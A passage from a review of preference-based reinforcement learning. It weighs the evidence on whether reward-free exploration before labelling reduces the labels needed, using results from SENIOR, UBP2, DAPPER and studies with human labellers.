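Ni and colleagues compared the methods on six arm tasks with a scripted teacher and five runs each. The budget was 250 labels on four tasks and 1,000 on the other two. They added SENIOR both to PEBBLE and to MRN, a method that also adjusts the reward model according to how well the value function fits the labels. These are the average success rates:

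| Method | After 500,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 48% | 53% |
| QPA | 45% | 53% |
| RUNE | 56% | 60% |
| MRN | 50% | 54% |
| PEBBLE with SENIOR | 76% | 86% |
| MRN with SENIOR | 88% | 97% |

Every method began with PEBBLE's 9,000-step exploration phase, and the table compares them after equal numbers of steps. SENIOR thus raised PEBBLE's success rate by 33 percentage points without extra pretraining or labels. Ni and colleagues also varied the label budget from 150 to 1,000 on two tasks. On the door-locking task, MRN with SENIOR succeeded almost every time with 250 labels, while the other methods needed at least 1,000. This is a fourfold reduction, but only for the stronger version of SENIOR on one task.

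QPA did no better than PEBBLE on average here, and it closed the window only 26% of the time, compared with 60% for PEBBLE. This fits QPA's small and uncertain gains on the arm tasks that Hu and colleagues tested. One possible reason is that recent clips don't show the window moving if the arm has not yet reached it, so more labels on those clips cannot teach the reward model much about closing it. Coverage may therefore stay useful for longer on arm tasks than on walking tasks.

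SENIOR's exploration reward could have a similar weakness at the start, because it can lead the arm towards the lock only if some labelled clips show the hand near the lock. The initial phase might supply those clips, but the experiments do not include SENIOR without that phase.

### Starting without a separate phase

*UBP2* offers the closest thing to a test of whether an agent needs pretraining at all. Its agent starts with no stored experience and no pretrained models. It learns several dynamics, reward and value models while it acts, and uses them as follows:

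1. The planner samples 512 possible sequences of 7 or 11 actions and predicts where each would lead.
2. It scores each sequence by its predicted rewards and the predicted value of its last state, with bonuses for uncertainty in the reward, the dynamics and the value.
3. It improves the best sequences over several rounds, carries out the first action and plans again.
4. Every 2,500 steps, the system asks for 12 to 50 labels. It favours pairs in which the models predict a strong preference for one clip but also disagree.
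5. Once the label budget runs out, a learned policy takes over from the planner.

The experiments cover ten robot-arm tasks, with a scripted teacher and 10-step clips. The table shows success rates averaged over the first million steps, so success early in training counts as much as success at the end. The version without bonuses uses the same kinds of models but does not use uncertainty to plan or choose queries.

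| Task | Labels | UBP2 | UBP2 without bonuses | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close door | 500 | 97.8 | 95.6 | 91.5 | 94.2 |
| Close window | 500 | 93.1 | 74.7 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Press handle | 1,000 | 93.4 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 81.5 |
| Press coffee button | 1,000 | 86.2 | 75.3 | 90.4 | 87.7 |
| Open faucet | 2,000 | 89.5 | 83.6 | 83.1 | 80.1 |
| Open door | 2,000 | 70.7 | 61.5 | 41.7 | 48.2 |
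| Unlock door | 2,500 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
| Sweep object into hole | 5,000 | 36.4 | 1.1 | 35.5 | 28.3 |
| Open drawer | 5,000 | 77.7 | 43.7 | 35.9 | 38.1 |
| Hammer nail | 10,000 | 29.9 | 14.8 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| Average | | 76.1 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 61.6 |

RUNE and MRN normally explore for 9,000 steps before the first query, as they did in experiments by Liang et al. and Ni et al. If they did so here too, UBP2 beat two pretrained methods by about 15 percentage points without a separate pretraining phase. That phase takes up 0.9% of the million steps, so it could have lowered the averages of RUNE and MRN by less than one point. All the methods had the same label budgets and number of real environment steps, but UBP2 also trains on many imagined steps, which take computing time.

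Pretraining is therefore not necessary to match these methods at these label budgets. Even the version without bonuses, which neither pretrained nor sought out uncertainty, did about as well as RUNE and MRN. But UBP2, unlike RUNE and MRN, plans with a dynamics model, so the comparison cannot show how much pretraining helped those two methods or whether it would help UBP2. It also does not measure how many labels are saved, since the main comparison uses only one label budget per task.

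UBP2 also still uses reward-free exploration. Removing its bonus for uncertain dynamics lowered the average from 76.1 to 69.8, and removing its method of choosing queries lowered it to 69.3. Removing its bonus for reward uncertainty, the kind RUNE relies on, lowered it only to 75.5. The dynamics bonus needs neither rewards nor labels, so it serves much the same purpose as a pretraining phase but continues until the labels run out. It probably also starts before the first label. If the first labels arrive after 2,500 steps, the planner has only an untrained reward model until then, and uncertainty about the dynamics is one of its few useful signals.

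Learning the dynamics well enough to plan may also be harder on other tasks. With camera images as input, UBP2 did better than the methods without dynamics models on Walker walking but worse on Cheetah running.

The obvious next experiment would add a 9,000-step exploration phase to UBP2 and remove it from RUNE, QPA and SENIOR, testing each with several label budgets. PEBBLE's ablation on the Quadruped cannot replace this experiment, because PEBBLE has no exploration bonus after labelling begins. An agent that keeps exploring might make up for skipping the first phase within a few sessions, or it might need that phase to make its first labels informative enough to guide the rest.

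## Evidence from human labellers

Experiments with scripted teachers, even B-Pref's error-prone ones, cannot show whether people find a pretrained agent's early clips easier to judge. A scripted teacher's labels are equally reliable for any two pairs of clips with the same rewards, even if one pair shows a robot walking slowly and the other shows it thrashing on the floor. Few experiments have used human labellers, who are needed to test the claim.

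### PEBBLE's trials with people

Lee and colleagues gave the feedback themselves. They taught a Hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons and a cart to swing a pole with another 50. They used 200 comparisons to teach the Quadruped to wave a front leg, and another 200 to teach the Walker to walk on both legs. Each clip lasted one second, and the labelling took at most an hour. They could also choose between variations, such as which leg the Quadruped waved, so the behaviour followed from their answers.

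All of these agents explored before receiving any labels, so the trials show that a person can teach such behaviour with few labels after exploration, but not that exploration reduced the number needed. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 comparisons to teach their backflip, 18 times as many, but the two systems also differed in ways other than exploration.

Exploration could well matter more here than in the scripted tests, because a few wasted queries use up much of such a small budget. However, the labellers had built the system and knew what to look for. The students who judged backflips for Cheng and colleagues often disagreed with the experts' reward, so a newcomer might need many more labels than PEBBLE's labellers did.

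### When clips look too much alike

Mu and colleagues tested how accurately people choose between similar clips. They grouped pairs of clips by the difference in true return and labelled 60 pairs at each level of difference. The smaller the difference, the less often the labels agreed with the true reward.

The labellers were again the authors, and they followed written instructions that closely match the hidden rewards. For the walking Quadruped, the instructions ranked standing upright first, then speed, then body height. Like the advice Muslimani and Taylor gave about the pole, such instructions may provide some of the benefit expected from pretraining, without using any environment steps.

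In a second study, Mu and colleagues compared the pairs that S-EPOA selects with those from three other methods. They gave 20 labels in each of three runs per method, and agreed with the true reward more often on S-EPOA's pairs. If people are right about 75% of the time, two methods with only 60 labels each have to differ by about 15 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

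The advantage could come from S-EPOA's pretraining or from its rule for choosing pairs. A test using pairs from the same pretrained agent, but chosen by the ordinary disagreement rule, would have separated the two effects. The study had no untrained agent, and the paper does not report when in training the 20 queries were made, so the result provides little evidence about the first queries.

Pairs can be made clearer without changing the agent. In *CLARIFY*, Mu and colleagues use earlier "can't tell" answers to learn a map that places easily confused clips close together. They then favour pairs at distances where labellers have usually given a clear answer. The method selects pairs from fixed recordings, and in a test with people its pairs, too, were easier to tell apart.

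### When clips differ but neither is better

Kadokawa and colleagues measured how often people cannot rank two clips, using videos of a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Five people saw a reference video of the robot walking with its body level and 45 centimetres high, along with two videos of it walking at other heights and tilts. They picked the one closer to the reference or answered "Can't decide". Each person judged the same 105 pairs.

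For a robot with height $h$ in centimetres and tilt θ in degrees, the distance from the target is

$$e = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\left(\frac{|h-45|}{40}+\frac{|\theta|}{20}\right)$$

and the difficulty of a pair depends on the gap between its two values of $e$. A robot crouching at 37 centimetres is easy to tell from one standing tall at 53, but both are 8 centimetres off, so the gap is 0. If one robot matches the target and the other is 61 centimetres high and tilted by 8 degrees, the gap is 0.57.

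On the pairs with the smallest gaps, participants answered "Can't decide" about 60% of the time. Above a gap of 0.4, they always made a choice. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every gap, and always right above 0.3. Out of 100 of the hardest pairs, a person would therefore rank about 40 and get at least 32 right, which is roughly three pairs for each correct label, compared with one when the gap is large. Easier pairs could cut the number of queries to about a third, ignoring any difference in how informative each label is.

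However, all the robots in these videos could walk, so the study does not show how people judge a robot that is still flailing after ten episodes of exploration.

### Comparing separate policies

Kadokawa and colleagues' method, DAPPER, tries to produce pairs that a person can rank. It repeats these steps:

1. It trains a new policy from random weights. The policy's reward comes partly from the reward model and partly from a discriminator, a network that estimates whether a person could rank two clips.
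2. It pairs clips from the new policy with clips from earlier policies and asks for ten labels.
3. It trains the reward model on the answers that express a preference, and the discriminator on whether the person could decide.

The policy's reward is

$$r = 0.4\,R^H + 0.6\,R^D$$

where $R^H$ is the predicted preference reward and $R^D$ is the discriminator's estimate, averaged over the earlier policies. A policy with a preference reward of 0.5 and an estimate of 0.9 gets 0.74, while one with 0.8 and 0.3 gets only 0.50. Being easy to rank can therefore outweigh being good.

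DAPPER is also more likely to select earlier policies that should be easy to rank against the new one. But with the published formula and setting, this changes a policy's chance of selection by at most 0.1%, so nearly all the benefit must come from how the policies are trained.

To count queries, Kadokawa and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a simulated annotator that does not rank pairs with a gap below 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. DAPPER still needed hundreds of queries, about a tenth as many as earlier methods, including PEBBLE with its exploration phase. At the 0.4 threshold, the methods that compare clips from a single policy did not reach the target within 2,000 queries.

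Exploring first evidently did not keep PEBBLE's pairs of clips easy to rank. This is only moderate evidence against pretraining, because exploration had little to add in this setting. Hand-written constraints pushed the robot to walk forward at about 1 metre per second, so its clips could be coherent without exploration. The reward model also used hand-picked features, which in this task were only height and tilt.

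More telling evidence comes from a variant of DAPPER that rewarded each new policy for being as different as possible from the earlier ones. Entropy rewards and skill discovery also encourage difference for its own sake. The annotator could rank plenty of the variant's pairs, but it explored too much and approached the target less efficiently. DAPPER also did worse with no reward for distinct policies, needing more than three times as many queries at the strictest setting.

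In a separate test, GPT-5, which can interpret images, also served as an annotator, judging from frames of the videos. It failed to decide on 24% of DAPPER's pairs and 47% of the pairs from Christiano and colleagues' method. When it did choose, it was right on 85% of DAPPER's pairs and 62% of the others.

DAPPER needs a lot of machine time to achieve its gains. Each new policy takes about 4.9 million simulated steps, or 12 to 13 minutes, and yields ten queries that a person answers in about 70 seconds. At that rate, giving 300 labels would take a person 35 minutes of work spread over nearly seven hours. S-EPOA, by comparison, pretrains only once, for up to a million steps.

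### Does exploration make sense to a viewer?

These studies support half of the argument for pretraining. People make more mistakes when two clips have nearly equal returns, and most pairs of clips from an untrained agent are like this. There is also slight evidence that people can usually judge an agent that has explored. The annotator who labelled drone flights for Merk and colleagues rarely answered "can't tell", and called a tie on only 7.6% of the remaining pairs. However, these answers cover the whole of training, so they don't isolate how well people judge an agent after it has explored.

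The other half of the argument, that exploration produces differences a person cares about, lacks evidence. An unfamiliar movement may mean nothing to a viewer. A Cheetah somersaulting on the spot looks nothing like one sliding along on its back, but someone who wants it to run has little reason to prefer either. The crouching robot and the tall one present the same problem. Mu and colleagues make a similar objection to entropy-based exploration, but they did not test it by showing people clips from exploring and untrained agents.

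People also respond to how a movement looks, which its return may not capture. In the user study of *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the true return shown above each one, as a guide for ambiguous pairs. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the clip with the lower return, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. The drone's annotator had written its reward by hand but often disagreed with it. Exploratory movement is often clumsy, so a person may give an unhelpful answer on a pair that a scripted teacher would label informatively.

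To test whether exploration before labelling makes pairs easier to judge, researchers could show people a shuffled mix of pairs from untrained agents and from agents that had explored for 10,000 steps, and compare how often they answer "can't tell" for each kind. Roughly 100 pairs of each kind would give a good chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 40%. At seven seconds a pair, the labelling would take less than half an hour.

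### Trials with and without pretraining

No published trial appears to have had people teach agents with and without reward-free exploration under otherwise equal conditions, in simulation or on a real robot. The closest trials, such as Muslimani and Taylor's with 16 participants, vary what the reward model has learned beforehand.

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, also measured whether pretraining makes queries easier to answer. On each of four tasks, one expert trained two agents whose reward models had been pretrained on earlier tasks and two ordinary PEBBLE agents, side by side. On the two harder tasks, closing a window and closing a door with a robot arm, the expert skipped fewer of the pretrained agents' queries and answered them more accurately.

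Hejna and Sadigh think this is because the pretrained reward model leads the arm to touch objects, which makes its clips easier to tell apart. PEBBLE never learned to close the window, but it made some progress on the door, which an arm can close by slamming into it.

Three more people joined the expert on a simpler task, in which a simulated arm reaches for a point. Each of the four gave 48 labels to one agent of each type, and the pretrained agent did better every time. This time, though, the pretrained agent's queries were not noticeably easier to answer, so its advantage must have come mainly from what the reward model had already learned.

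Pretraining made queries easier for one expert on two tasks. But for the arm tasks, the reward model had already learned from 1.5 million scripted labels, 6,000 for each of 250 variations of ten tasks. The results with the expert's labels therefore show the benefit of already knowing roughly what people want from an arm, which an agent cannot learn from exploration alone.

None of the agents in this trial, including the PEBBLE agents, explored before the first query. Hejna and Sadigh left this phase out because they had found that it did not greatly improve results on arm tasks, although they give no scores. They argue that a walking or running robot can quickly explore enough of its possible states, while an arm has to reach a particular object and then handle it. If they are right, a person may find clips of an arm waving in the air as hard to judge after exploration as before it. That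 would be a serious limitation, because arm tasks have the most labels to save.

Several of these studies used real robots, but only to run policies already trained in simulation. The Franka arm used by Hejna and Sadigh, the UR5 arm used by Ni and colleagues, and the ANYmal all ran policies trained on scripted or simulated labels. The drone flew policies trained on a person's labels, including one for a vertical figure of eight, for which nobody had written a reward. There was no comparison flight with a policy trained without exploration.

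Ni and colleagues' tests on the real arm show the risk of relying on simulation. Over four tasks with doors and boxes, PEBBLE succeeded 80% of the time in simulation and 34% on the real arm, with 20 attempts per task. The stronger version of SENIOR dropped from 98% to 84%. The gap between the two methods was almost three times as large on the real arm, and a difference between agents with and without exploration could change as much.
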